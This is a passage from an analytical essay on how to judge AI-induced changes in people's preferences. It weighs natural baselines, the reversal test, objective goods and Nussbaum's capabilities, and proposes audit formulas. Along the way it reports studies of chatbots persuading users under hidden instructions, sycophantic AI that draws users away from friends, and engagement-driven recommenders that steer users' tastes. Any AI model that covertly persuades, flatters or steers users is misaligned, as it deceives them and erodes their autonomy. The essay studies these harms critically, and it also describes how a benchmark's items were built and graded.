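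The hidden arguments had little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested questions to everyone's version of the app, but by the end 40% of the group had still never seen basic income mentioned. Lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the chatbot's arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

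The open conversation may look somewhat stronger than it is because people answered the questions immediately after it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot praise social media to people who were paid to discuss it. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks. The 21 points might shrink too.

The chatbot argued against basic income with people who supported it and for basic income with people who opposed it, so opposite shifts could have cancelled out in an average. The researchers therefore measured how far people moved in the direction the chatbot had argued.

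This is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, on one issue that few Americans have strong views about. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the comparison would miss any effect that both versions had, such as making people more eager to ask an AI for advice. The hidden persuasion also had less effect, but that doesn't necessarily make it less objectionable.

### Chatbot trials with a no-AI group

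To find out how chatbots themselves affect people, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) note in *Optimising for Flourishing* that few studies of mental health and flourishing include such a group. Those that do differ in what they give that group instead of a chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health, which includes their sense of belonging and their satisfaction with their social activities.

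The word games help to separate the effect of Replika from the effect of having any daily task on a screen, but they don't show what people would otherwise have done with the ten minutes. They might have called a friend. The trial is also weak evidence that Replika makes no difference, because it was small. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 will usually miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and larger chatbot trials have found effects of about that size. The main outcomes were about how people's social lives were going, and someone's preferences can change without affecting their social life.

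*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* compared talking to an AI with talking to a human. In two of its experiments, people said which they would prefer for discussing an emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally wanted a human. This result is closer to an induced preference shift. But the human was another participant in the study, so the comparison is between an AI and a supportive stranger, and the AI might have compared less well with a good friend. The researchers also asked about future choices straight after the chat, when any effect was likely to be strongest.

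A trial can include a no-AI group but not use it in the most important comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Each week, they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family. People still favoured friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. Those with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

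Both results compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so they show the effect of sycophancy. If the neutral AI also drew people away from their friends, the total effect of the sycophantic one would be larger than 0.37. The no-AI group can't settle this, because the weekly question was about the AI each person had been given. That group completed only the opening and closing surveys, so comparing it with the others would also mix the effect of AI with the effect of 12 sessions spent thinking about personal problems. Members of that group who already used ChatGPT could presumably keep using it between the surveys.

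In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. The study had no group without AI, but the group with the colder versions came close to one. People who got the warmer versions ended up 5.8 points keener on a 100-point scale to seek AI companionship in future, yet they were enjoying the conversations less. At the start, they found the AI 11 points more engaging than people with the colder versions did, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points.

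In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. They were less interested in AI companionship than the people who had talked to an AI all month, which suggests that regular use increases demand. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start. If they had assigned people randomly and asked both groups the same questions equally often, the single-conversation group would have approximated a month without the AI well.

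## Whether the course without the AI deserves authority

Suppose an auditor could look up exactly what each person would have wanted if she had never used the AI. He would then know how much the AI had changed her preferences, but he would still need a reason to think that it shouldn't have changed them.

People who use the natural-shift standard rarely give that reason in full. Their argument seems to run like this:

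1. The preferences a person would have formed without the AI are more her own than the ones it gave her.
2. A person's own preferences have authority over how others should treat her.
3. So an AI that moves her away from the preferences she would have formed needs a justification.

This conclusion implies that the authority of the course without the AI needs a justification, which may exist, so it doesn't yet support a formula that penalises every departure from that course.

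The second premise seems safe when applied to preferences that somebody actually has. Maya's liking for vegetables reached 9 with the recipe app and would have been 5 without it. She has never had the weaker preference, so it is odd to say that respecting her preferences means deferring to it. A defender can reply that the app produced the 9. The app's influence is a good reason to distrust the 9, but it doesn't justify relying on the 5 instead.

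### Influences that came before the AI

The first premise is harder to defend, because removing an AI leaves a person's other influences in place. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that advertisers, political campaigners, therapists, teachers and government "nudging units" already influence people on purpose. Suppose a man wants a new car every three years because he has watched car adverts since he was a boy, and a budgeting chatbot talks him out of it. If the baseline is his life without the chatbot, the wish for a new car counts as his own and its loss counts as the AI's doing, even though the main difference between the two influences is that the adverts came first.

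Family pressure is harder to judge. A student's parents have told her since she was six that she will be a doctor, and without an AI she would want to be one. Her AI study assistant asks what she enjoys, and she ends up wanting to design bridges. Her parents know her and she can argue with them, which counts in favour of their influence, but she depended on them for everything while they were forming her ambitions.

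The premise looks plainly false in the case of addiction. A gambler may have felt the same craving without any AI, yet he may regard it as the part of himself that is least his own. Kanwal and Tran note that when bioethicists decide whether a patient can consent, they similarly distinguish autonomous preferences from those that come from coercion or illness.

Deprivation can shape people's preferences without their feeling a craving or noticing any pressure. A girl who lives where girls leave school at 12 may not want to stay on. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. If an AI reading tutor leaves the girl wanting to go to secondary school, it has moved her far from the course she would have followed without it, but it is hard to believe that her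 old indifference was more her own than her new wish is.

An AI might also make someone's preferences more her own by correcting a mistake. In earlier research that Kanwal and Tran describe, students' preferences about their education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting those beliefs changed what the students preferred. An AI tutor that corrected the same beliefs would induce a preference shift, but few students would want to return to their mistaken beliefs.

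A defender could answer that AI is a different kind of influence. Parents, friends and adverts pull in different directions, and a person has years to weigh them against each other. A recommender can try thousands of approaches on millions of people and learn which one works on a particular person. This is a good reason to watch recommenders more closely than parents or friends. But it also applies to a well-targeted advert, and it hardly applies to a simple chatbot that answers questions about tax. On this view, how far a preference is a person's own depends on how it was produced, and the involvement of an AI is only a rough guide to that.

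### The reversal test

Many people will still feel that it is better to leave preferences alone. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check whether such a feeling comes from status quo bias, the mistake of judging an option better because it keeps things as they are.

Bostrom and Ord cite a study that asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Some customers may have grown used to what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that bias is hard to prove from any single study, and they rely on a much larger body of similar evidence.

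Bostrom and Ord's test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences. That person then considers whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few points on a long scale can be better than those on both sides, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. If nobody can explain the coincidence, we should suspect bias.

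Suppose a woman's interest in politics would be 5 out of 10 without her news app. A critic thinks raising it to 6 would be bad for her because she would be angrier, and lowering it to 4 would be bad because she would know less. The critic then has to explain why 5 is better for her than either 4 or 6.

Sometimes there is a reason to favor the existing preference. Someone who has spent twenty years finding out how much company she likes may well be near her best level. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar argument about the size of the human heart, which evolution has had time to adjust, but not about a sweet tooth, which helped people when calories were scarce and harms them when sweet food is always available. The argument is even weaker for a taste that advertisers have adjusted to sell more chocolate. Changing a preference can also do harm in itself, for example if a couple's friendships depend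 on a shared hobby.

To deal with costs like these, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Their example is a poison that dulls everyone's intelligence, but the test works for preferences too. Suppose a new phone game is about to cut a boy's appetite for reading from 5 to 3, and a reading app can add 2 points that will last. Most parents would welcome the app. A year later the game shuts down, and his appetite for reading starts to climb towards 7. Hardly anyone would want to push it back to 5. But then it is hard to see why adding the same 2 points would have been bad without the game.

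The example separates two things that people mean by the status quo. The parents keep the boy's reading at its present level when they welcome the app, which fits the starting-state baseline, but they follow the inaction baseline when they decline to intervene and let it climb to 7. Someone who is merely attached to the status quo can easily switch between these baselines without noticing.

The test works best for quantities that vary smoothly, and Bostrom and Ord say that it gives a less definite answer about very large changes. Losing one's faith, for instance, isn't much like moving from 5 to 4. More importantly, the test is about consequences and largely sets aside duties not to interfere. The critic of the news app could object that a news company has no business deciding this for her, whether or not 5 was best.

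Even this claim can face a reversal test, because control over other people also comes in degrees. Bostrom and Ord ask those who oppose giving parents more control over their children's traits whether parents should have less control than they have now. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to think they should, so his view may pass the test. Similarly, someone who thinks technology companies already have too much influence over what people want isn't defending the status quo. The reversal test is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks the natural course is best for the person, but a much less serious one for anyone who only doubts that a company is entitled to change it.

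### Two meanings of "natural"

Bostrom and Ord speculate that status quo bias may also explain some of the appeal of "the natural". In research on preference change, the word has further appeal because it has two meanings. A natural preference can be what a person would want without the AI, or what she would want if nothing prevented her from making an informed choice. Carroll and colleagues (2022) began with the second meaning, imagining a user who can take in everything on offer and control how her tastes develop, but then settled for a user with a random feed.

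The two meanings of "natural" can lead to opposite conclusions. Take a girl in a small town who has never met an engineer. Her interest in engineering would be 1 out of 10 without an AI, and 7 if she knew about every career. A careers chatbot raises it to 6. If "natural" means without the AI, the chatbot has moved her 5 points off her natural course. If it means fully informed, the chatbot has reduced her distance from that course from 6 points to 1.

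We have some reason to respect preferences formed with full information. But using full information as the standard assumes that preferences are better when people know more and choose for themselves instead of relying on someone else's selection. Sensible people reject both ideas in parts of their lives. A recovering gambler keeps casino adverts out of sight, and a woman who got her taste in music from her older brother may be glad that she never had to search the whole catalogue. Neither has to accept that their tastes would be truer if they had unlimited access.

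The other meaning, how the person would have changed without the AI, involves no such view, but it also gives us no reason to defer to the result. A craving or a narrow upbringing doesn't gain authority just because no AI was involved. The argument for the baseline seems convincing when we justify it by thinking of the informed person but measure it by thinking of the person without the AI.

A random feed may be a fair approximation if the recommender's own selection was the main obstacle to an informed choice. But the girl's main obstacle is her small town. The method that Farquhar and colleagues consider most principled also requires a judgment. It forecasts people's preferences under a default policy that designers regard as trustworthy, and calling a policy trustworthy means judging which influences are acceptable.

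### Why a larger shift need not be worse

In the experiment on basic income by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved people much further than weeks of hidden persuasion did. Yet most people would probably object more to an assistant with secret instructions. This suggests that departing from the baseline isn't what makes an influence wrong, because larger departures would then generally be worse.

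People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than people who had chatted with one about autumn. The hidden version's rating differed from an ordinary assistant's by only 0.13 standard deviations. Someone who thinks she is getting neutral help with her budget has less reason to look up the other side or stop listening than someone who knows she is hearing only one side. Hiding the persuasion is objectionable for that reason, even if the arguments never change her mind.

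The hidden version made people slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. But we can't use people's complaints to measure wrongness either. They rated the open chatbot as much more biased than the hidden one, presumably because its bias was easier to see.

Openness doesn't make persuasion harmless, since an open argument can rely on false claims. The size of the effect matters too, because it affects how much damage a wrongful influence does. Velez and colleagues note that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election. But we can't judge from size alone whether anyone should have tried to produce that effect. Yet Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitude change in people who can't choose whether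 to see the message, and leave aside whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

### Caution, responsibility and distrust

A defender of the baseline can make a good case without claiming that natural preferences are more a person's own. One defence, which underlies the safe shifts that Carroll and colleagues proposed, is that if we can't tell which changes are good, an AI should stay close to the changes we trust.

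Bostrom and Ord would object that an unknown change may turn out better than expected, so uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. With some AI systems, however, there is a reason to expect losses. A recommender trained for engagement favours changes that keep people on the app. Suppose there are 100 ways to change a user's tastes, of which 50 would improve her life and 50 would make it worse. Only 10 of them would keep her on the app for longer, and 8 of those are harmful, because compulsive habits hold people better than contented ones do. A random change would then have a 50% chance of being harmful, but a change that the recommender finds would have an 80% chance. It would also reach every user at about the same time, whereas a relative's bad influence is limited to one family.

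This is a strong argument for caution about systems that gain by changing people, but a weaker one for caution about a tutor whose developer has no such incentive. It also assumes that the natural course is fairly safe, which isn't true for a gambler who is about to lose his house.

Another defence is that a company is responsible for its own influence but not, in the same way, for anyone else's. It built the chatbot that the girl in the small town uses, but it didn't raise her. When a court awards damages for an injury, it generally tries to put the victim where she would have been without the injury, even if she was poor and unhappy before, because the defendant owes her only for the injury. The baseline similarly separates a company's effect on someone from everything else that has happened to her. A preference that nobody ever had can therefore matter as the right point to measure from,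 even if nobody should admire it.

The comparison with damages also shows the limits of this defence. A court first has to find the defendant liable, then works out how much the victim lost. The baseline can help measure the loss, but it can't establish liability. Companies can also deserve credit for the changes they cause, as the reading tutor's developer would, and they can be responsible for what they leave unchanged. If a man tells his companion chatbot about his gambling debts every night for a year, its developer can't defend the chatbot's failure to address the problem by showing that he gambles no more than he would have without it.

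Farquhar and colleagues suggest that for things like political views, there may be no correct ranking of preferences from better to worse, or that it may be unethical to build one into a system. Even if a good ranking exists, we may not trust an AI's designers to write it down. They add that we might want some systems to have a limited role, much as we may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

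This worry deserves a lot of weight. A company that decided what its users ought to want would be tempted to favor its own products. People who disagree about what is good can also agree on a rule against steering. A believer and an atheist may both want an assistant that doesn't try to change anyone's religious views, though each thinks millions of people hold mistaken ones. Their agreement shows only that neither wants a company to correct those views, not that the views would be sound without the assistant. Their rule also concerns what the assistant tries to do, while the baseline measures what it causes. As Kanwal and Tran say, it isn't plausible to stop AI systems from influencing preferences altogether.

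### Using the baseline as an alarm

Carroll and colleagues, who propose natural baselines, acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the natural course is not guaranteed to be "perfect", and that training an AI on it means giving up on helping people do better than that course. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Kanwal and Tran consider a no-intervention baseline appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient where people's existing course already involves structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, they say, an AI may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. But somebody then has to decide which courses are harmful. The baseline doesn't help with that decision, because an addict and a healthy person who each follow their natural course both show zero deviation from it.

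The natural course therefore lacks the authority to settle whether a change was good. We can still use it to decide which changes to investigate, as Carroll and colleagues do when they flag recommenders in their 2022 paper. But they also use the same comparison in training to penalize the AI for departures from the natural course, which treats those departures as bad without anyone investigating them. The AI receives the same penalty when a girl becomes interested in school as when she becomes equally interested in gambling.

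An alarm needs a much weaker justification. Large, unexplained departures only have to be worth investigating, and the arguments from caution and responsibility support that well. The company that caused the change should be the one to explain it, and a bad explanation matters more when more people were affected. Kanwal and Tran similarly hold that we should require more of a system the more influence it has. If a careers chatbot had moved thousands of girls towards engineering, an auditor could ask what it told them, whether that was true, and whether an engineering firm had paid for it. Good answers would clear the chatbot, even though the departure would be just as large.

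The alarm will also miss some cases, such as the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested, which moved opinion too little to cross any reasonable threshold. They suggest that independent auditors instead check whether a chatbot starts to give more politicised answers to the same questions. That could expose secret instructions even if they had persuaded nobody.

An auditor who uses only the natural-shift baseline will also miss the problem when a companion chatbot leaves a man gambling exactly as he would have done anyway. To see it, the auditor would have to ask about the man's debts, his sleep and whether he can still stop.

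## How a list of goods or capabilities judges a preference change

Debts and lost sleep are bad for the gambler whether or not he minds them or an AI caused them. An auditor who judges an induced preference shift by facts like these needs to know which facts matter and why. Philosophers who favour this approach agree that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it, but they disagree about what belongs on the list of such things and whether anyone should write a fixed list.

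### From desires to a list of goods

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but from then on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty. If satisfying more desires makes a life better, the drug improves yours, because you gain a strong new desire every day and satisfy it. Parfit finds this implausible, and he seems right.

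A defender of desire-based standards can reply that only preferences about a life as a whole should count. Before and after the injection, you would rather not be an addict, so the drug is bad for you. This reply works because the addict still regrets the addiction. It doesn't help with Alice, because her assistant changed her view of how she should live as well as her eating habits.

Parfit also shows why people's satisfaction with a choice doesn't prove that they chose well. Suppose he will be glad of his choice whether he goes to a party or stays at home with *King Lear*. If being glad proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That is sensible for a single evening, but an AI that can make Alice content may also be able to make her very content, so the strength of her satisfaction may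 not show that the change was good for her.

On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit, who doesn't commit himself to the theory, lists knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent among the goods, and being deceived or manipulated among the bad things. He explains that on this theory we don't want to be deceived because deception is bad for us, whereas a desire theory says deception is bad for us because we don't want it. If a chatbot persuades a man not to mind its lies, the lies may therefore stop being bad for him on a desire theory, but they remain as bad as before on an objective list theory.

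*A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives a different set of examples, including meaningful knowledge and autonomy. Fletcher suggests that knowledge may count only when it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue, and leaves autonomy for later.

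To test an item, Fletcher imagines two lives with the same goods, except that one has more friendship. If the two lives seem equally good, friendship probably doesn't belong on the list. Rice also appeals to considered judgments. Critics call such lists arbitrary, and Fletcher answers that hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either, because every explanation stops somewhere. That is a fair reply to hedonists, but it won't reassure a company that has failed an audit because of an item it thinks doesn't belong on the list.

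The goods on Fletcher's list all consist partly of attitudes. Nobody has a friend she doesn't care about, or achieves something she wasn't aiming at. He points this out to answer the worry that a life could count as good according to a list even if the person living it doesn't care about anything in it. It also means that an AI can destroy a good directly by changing what someone wants. If a chatbot makes a woman stop caring about her oldest friend, she has lost the friendship, even if the two still have lunch every month.

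A change in preferences can also create a good. Parfit suggests that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have little value for someone who doesn't want them, and that pleasure in many other things may have no value. A person's good may consist in having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them. On this view, a bored pupil who already knows her historical dates gains a lot when a tutor gets her to love history.

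Happiness and pleasure are on Fletcher's list too, so Alice's assistant does her some good by soothing her. If an auditor adds up the goods, enough contentment could outweigh the damage to her health, and a restaurant that lowers its diners' standards might pass again. Fletcher doesn't say how much each good matters, or whether a good life requires some of them no matter how much it has of the others. A list protects people from being made easier to satisfy only if there are some losses that contentment can't make up for.

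### Goods that come from human nature

Perfectionists try to say what the goods have in common. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad sense of "perfectionism", in which a theory just lists objective goods, from a narrower sense, in which those goods all develop human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, rationality is the usual example because it is a capacity essential to human nature.

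Hurka (1993) holds in *Perfectionism* that people should develop the properties that are essential to humans and that depend on their being living things. An auditor can use this view to justify each item on a list of goods, and to ask whether people think better or worse after using an AI. But Hurka rejects the traditional view that perfecting yourself necessarily involves treating others well. A chatbot that made a man cleverer and more ruthless could therefore count as improving his life, while on Fletcher's list he would have lost some virtue.

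Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, doubts that we can learn what to value from human nature. Children are probably born with a capacity for cruelty, she argues, but nobody thinks a child is stunted if that capacity never develops. We therefore have to decide for ourselves which capacities are worth developing.

### Capabilities with and without a fixed list

Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving. Sen points out that only the person fasting could choose to eat, and Nussbaum retells the example. In Sen's terms, a person's functionings are the things she actually does or is, and her capability is the combinations of functionings open to her. If we judge by capability, people may leave good opportunities unused without counting as worse off.

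In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) argues against a "fixed and final" list of the capabilities that matter. He explains that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or defending human rights, and need public discussion to choose and weigh them each time. A fixed list would also ignore what people learn later.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, objects that this leaves too much open. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate. When she put this to Sen in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it. She replies that some freedoms are inherently unjust. Her objection seems right for judging AI, because almost every app lets its users do something new. If every new option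 counted as a gain, an app that let people gamble at any hour would count as expanding their capabilities.

Her own list has ten items:

- **Life:** living to a normal age.
- **Bodily health:** including enough food and adequate shelter.
- **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice about sex and reproduction.
- **Senses, imagination and thought:** using them with the help of an adequate education, and with freedom of expression.
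- **Emotions:** loving, grieving and being angry with good reason, without a life blighted by fear.
- **Practical reason:** forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's plans.
- **Affiliation:** living with and caring about others, and having their respect.
- **Other species:** living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
- **Play:** laughing and enjoying leisure.
- **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

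Nussbaum justifies the list by arguing that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least an ample minimum of all ten capabilities. She concedes that dignity is a vague idea and that each item needs further argument. For instance, she defends play by pointing to women who do all the housework after a day's paid work and lose health, friendships and political influence as a result. She treats the list as open to revision and lets each nation set the exact minimums.

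More of one capability can't make up for too little of another, so Alice's contentment can't compensate for a serious loss of health. But the relevant loss would be the loss of her opportunity to be healthy, since Nussbaum wants governments to promote that opportunity and leave adults free not to take it.

### A companion chatbot and a woman with fewer friends

Suppose Nina used to see six friends regularly. She starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, and a year later she regularly sees only two of those friends and says she is content. We can judge what she now wants, what she can now do and be, and whether she can still form and revise her own aims.

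The change in what Nina wants is the hardest to judge. Some preferences may be bad to have in themselves, and Parfit mentions enjoying sadistic pleasure as a possible example. But plenty of people live well with two friends, and Nina's other four may have been dull or unkind. On Fletcher's list, she has lost something if she stopped caring about good friends, and gained something if she is happier. Edelman and colleagues argue that when a user's concern for social connection deteriorates, a model of her preferences can't represent the loss, and represents her as someone who simply wants to scroll.

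Whether Nina is more like the person who fasts or the one who starves depends on what she can do. Nussbaum distinguishes between internal and combined capabilities. Nina's internal capabilities include her confidence and her skill at listening. Her combined capability for friendship also depends on her surroundings, such as whether anyone would answer if she called. The chatbot could damage either kind of capability.

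It could also do so slowly. Nussbaum notes that people can lose an internal capability when they have no opportunity to use it, and Ruan and colleagues worry about this happening with chatbots. Someone who doesn't feel lonely may still become worse at connecting with people, because human friendships involve negotiation and sacrifice and a chatbot requires very little of either. Nina might be able to make friends this spring but not in two years, even if what she wants doesn't change any further.

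Losing the ability to make friends could then change the woman's preferences again. Nussbaum (2014) says that having capabilities prevents people from forming pessimistic adaptive preferences. If so, without that ability she may decide, like the fox, that she never much wanted friends.

Nussbaum also borrows an idea from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, that people need to be able to count on having a capability in the future. A chatbot company can change or withdraw its product. Ruan and colleagues cite a newspaper report about a woman in love with ChatGPT. Her companion lost its memories of her about once a week, and each time she grieved as if after a breakup. If the chatbot provides most of Nina's companionship, that companionship may be less secure than she thinks.

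An auditor could also examine Nina's power to form and revise her aims, which Nussbaum calls practical reason. It is one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, but she gives it a special place because people use it to choose among the others. The auditor could ask whether Nina can describe what she has given up, whether she can hear a friend's criticism without the chatbot explaining it away, and whether she makes decisions before consulting the chatbot. If this power is intact, Nina has a chance to notice a bad change and reverse it, and her contentment is stronger evidence.

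The three judgments can differ. If Nina thought carefully about how she spends her evenings, and her old friends would be delighted to hear from her, only her wants have changed and it is hard to see any harm. If the friends have moved on and she has lost the nerve to meet new ones, she couldn't spend her evenings with friends even if she wanted to again. If the chatbot talks her out of every doubt, she may have friends who would gladly see her but never seriously consider calling them.

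But Nina could keep the power to revise her aims and still use it badly. She might reflect for a month, decide in good faith to see nobody, and regret it at 60. Whether anyone should then overrule her is a separate question because, as Fletcher says, the fact that something is good for you doesn't mean others may force it on you.

### Comparing with a baseline or with a minimum

An auditor can use a list of goods to ask whether Nina has more or less of each good because of the chatbot, or to ask whether she has enough. Nussbaum similarly distinguishes using capabilities to compare nations, which she calls "comparative merely", from using them to define a minimum that a just society owes everyone.

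For a single person, write gᵢ(AI) for her level of good i with the AI, and gᵢ(B) for the level she would have had under a baseline B. The comparative version measures the change in each good:

Δᵢ = gᵢ(AI) − gᵢ(B)

The AI leaves her better placed if at least one of these changes is positive and none is negative, and worse placed if at least one is negative and none is positive. If some goods rise and others fall, the auditor must either weight them or report that there is no overall answer.

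For the threshold version, write mᵢ for the minimum level of good i. Her shortfall is

sᵢ(AI) = max(0, mᵢ − gᵢ(AI)),

which is zero if she has enough and positive if she doesn't. She is in a bad state if any shortfall is positive.

The baseline B appears in the comparative formula but not in the formula for the shortfall. **An auditor can therefore find out that Nina has fallen below a minimum without knowing what her life would have been like without the chatbot.** But to say that the chatbot put her there, he has to calculate

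sᵢ(AI) − sᵢ(B),

and B is back. Moving from preferences to objective goods doesn't get rid of the counterfactual problem. It makes the counterfactual unnecessary for describing a person's state, and leaves it necessary for deciding what caused that state.

Invented numbers show how much the two versions can differ. Suppose we could score people's opportunities for friendship from 0 to 10, with 3 as the minimum acceptable score. Nina's score was 6 before she got the chatbot, and would have fallen to 4 even without it because she moved to a new city. Omar is housebound and met a few people online because his chatbot encouraged him to. Ellen had a huge circle of friends and now has a moderate one.

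| Person | With the chatbot | Without it | Change | Shortfall now | Shortfall due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ellen | 5 | 9 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Nina and Omar are in the same position, since both need more company than they can get. An auditor who looked only at their shortfalls would not discover that the chatbot harmed one and helped the other. Ellen lost the most, but the threshold version does not flag her because she still has enough.

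Comparing Nina with her earlier self would avoid the counterfactual, but the resulting drop of 4 would include the effect of the move as well as the chatbot's. With the counterfactual, the pre-emption problem also returns if a rival chatbot would have cut her off from her friends in the same way.

The threshold version is most useful where the natural-shift standard does worst. The gambler shows no change from the baseline, but he may well fall below the minimum for health or control over his money. An auditor can check whether a girl who has talked to an AI tutor since she was three can read, has friends and can disagree with the tutor, even though nobody can say what she would otherwise have wanted. And if everyone in a country uses the same assistant, an auditor can still count how many people are isolated.

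When the goods are capabilities, even the threshold version involves a hypothetical, because saying that Nina could make friends means saying what would happen if she tried. Nussbaum admits that in practice we usually have to infer what people can do from what they actually do. But this hypothetical is about Nina as she is now, with the chatbot. She can call an old friend tomorrow and see what happens, whereas nobody can rerun the past year without the chatbot.

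Randomised trials can supply the missing baseline for groups. Suppose 12% of people assigned to use a chatbot end up below the minimum for affiliation, compared with 8% of those assigned to go without one. The difference of 4 percentage points is a net effect. The chatbot may have pushed 6% of people below the minimum and lifted 2% above it, and the trial can't show whether Nina was in either group.

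Setting the minimum is harder than the formula makes it look. A drop from 3.1 to 2.9 triggers an alarm, while Ellen can lose four points without triggering one. Nussbaum also designed her minimums as claims that citizens have on their governments, not as tests for products. If Omar falls below the minimum, his government may owe him help, but it doesn't follow that his chatbot's developer does.

The minimum can also drift, because Nussbaum lets each nation decide the details through its own politics. If most voters came to prefer chatbots to friends, they might lower the minimum for affiliation until Nina met it. Nussbaum holds that the quality of the arguments should decide what belongs on the list, not the number of supporters, but voters and judges would still have to assess those arguments. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the minimums before the AI is released and requiring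 a stated reason for any later change.

### Proposals for AI

Several researchers want AI developers to aim at something like a list of goods, though so far they have mostly set out plans. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that safety research concentrates on keeping AI away from harm. They compare it with twentieth-century psychology, which became good at diagnosing illness, though that alone couldn't show what a good life is. They want AI that stays safe and also actively supports flourishing, which in current research covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

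Laukkonen and colleagues don't want developers to decide what flourishing means for everyone. Users and communities would choose, and a user could authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals. This makes her power to revise her aims especially important. If an assistant can change what Alice regards as flourishing, her authorisation is open to the same doubts as her satisfaction was. Laukkonen and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim a full solution.

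*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* combines the comparative and threshold versions. It defines a system's value as its counterfactual contribution to people's durable capabilities to flourish, which requires a baseline. It also treats value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", so gains elsewhere can't make up for a serious loss. The requirement that capabilities be durable would cover Nina's dependence on a product that may disappear. But the paper deliberately contains no equations. To calculate a value, people would first have to agree on the beneficiaries, the baseline, the time horizon and the thresholds, which are the points they are most likely to disagree on.

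A companion paper by Ruan and colleagues comes closer to measurement. Their Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and their Return on Flourishing compares an AI's contribution to these with its costs and risks. They combine people's own ratings with evidence about behaviour and circumstances. This helps in Nina's case because the chatbot may have changed how she rates her social life, and a count of the people she saw last month doesn't depend on her ratings. The count still doesn't show whether she could have seen more people if she had wanted to, so the auditor would also need to measure opportunities. Ruan and colleagues describe possible business pilots but say that no field trial or randomised evaluation has validated the framework and that they haven't calibrated its weights.

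### A benchmark for human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants behave in six ways that should support human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment, which is close to Nussbaum's practical reason.

For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users. A model rated their quality, and the researchers selected 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. They sent these to 25 AI models and had another model, OpenAI's o3, mark every reply. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. When a student asks for guidance without the answer, for example, a reply that gives the answer away loses seven. These are the average scores:

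| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
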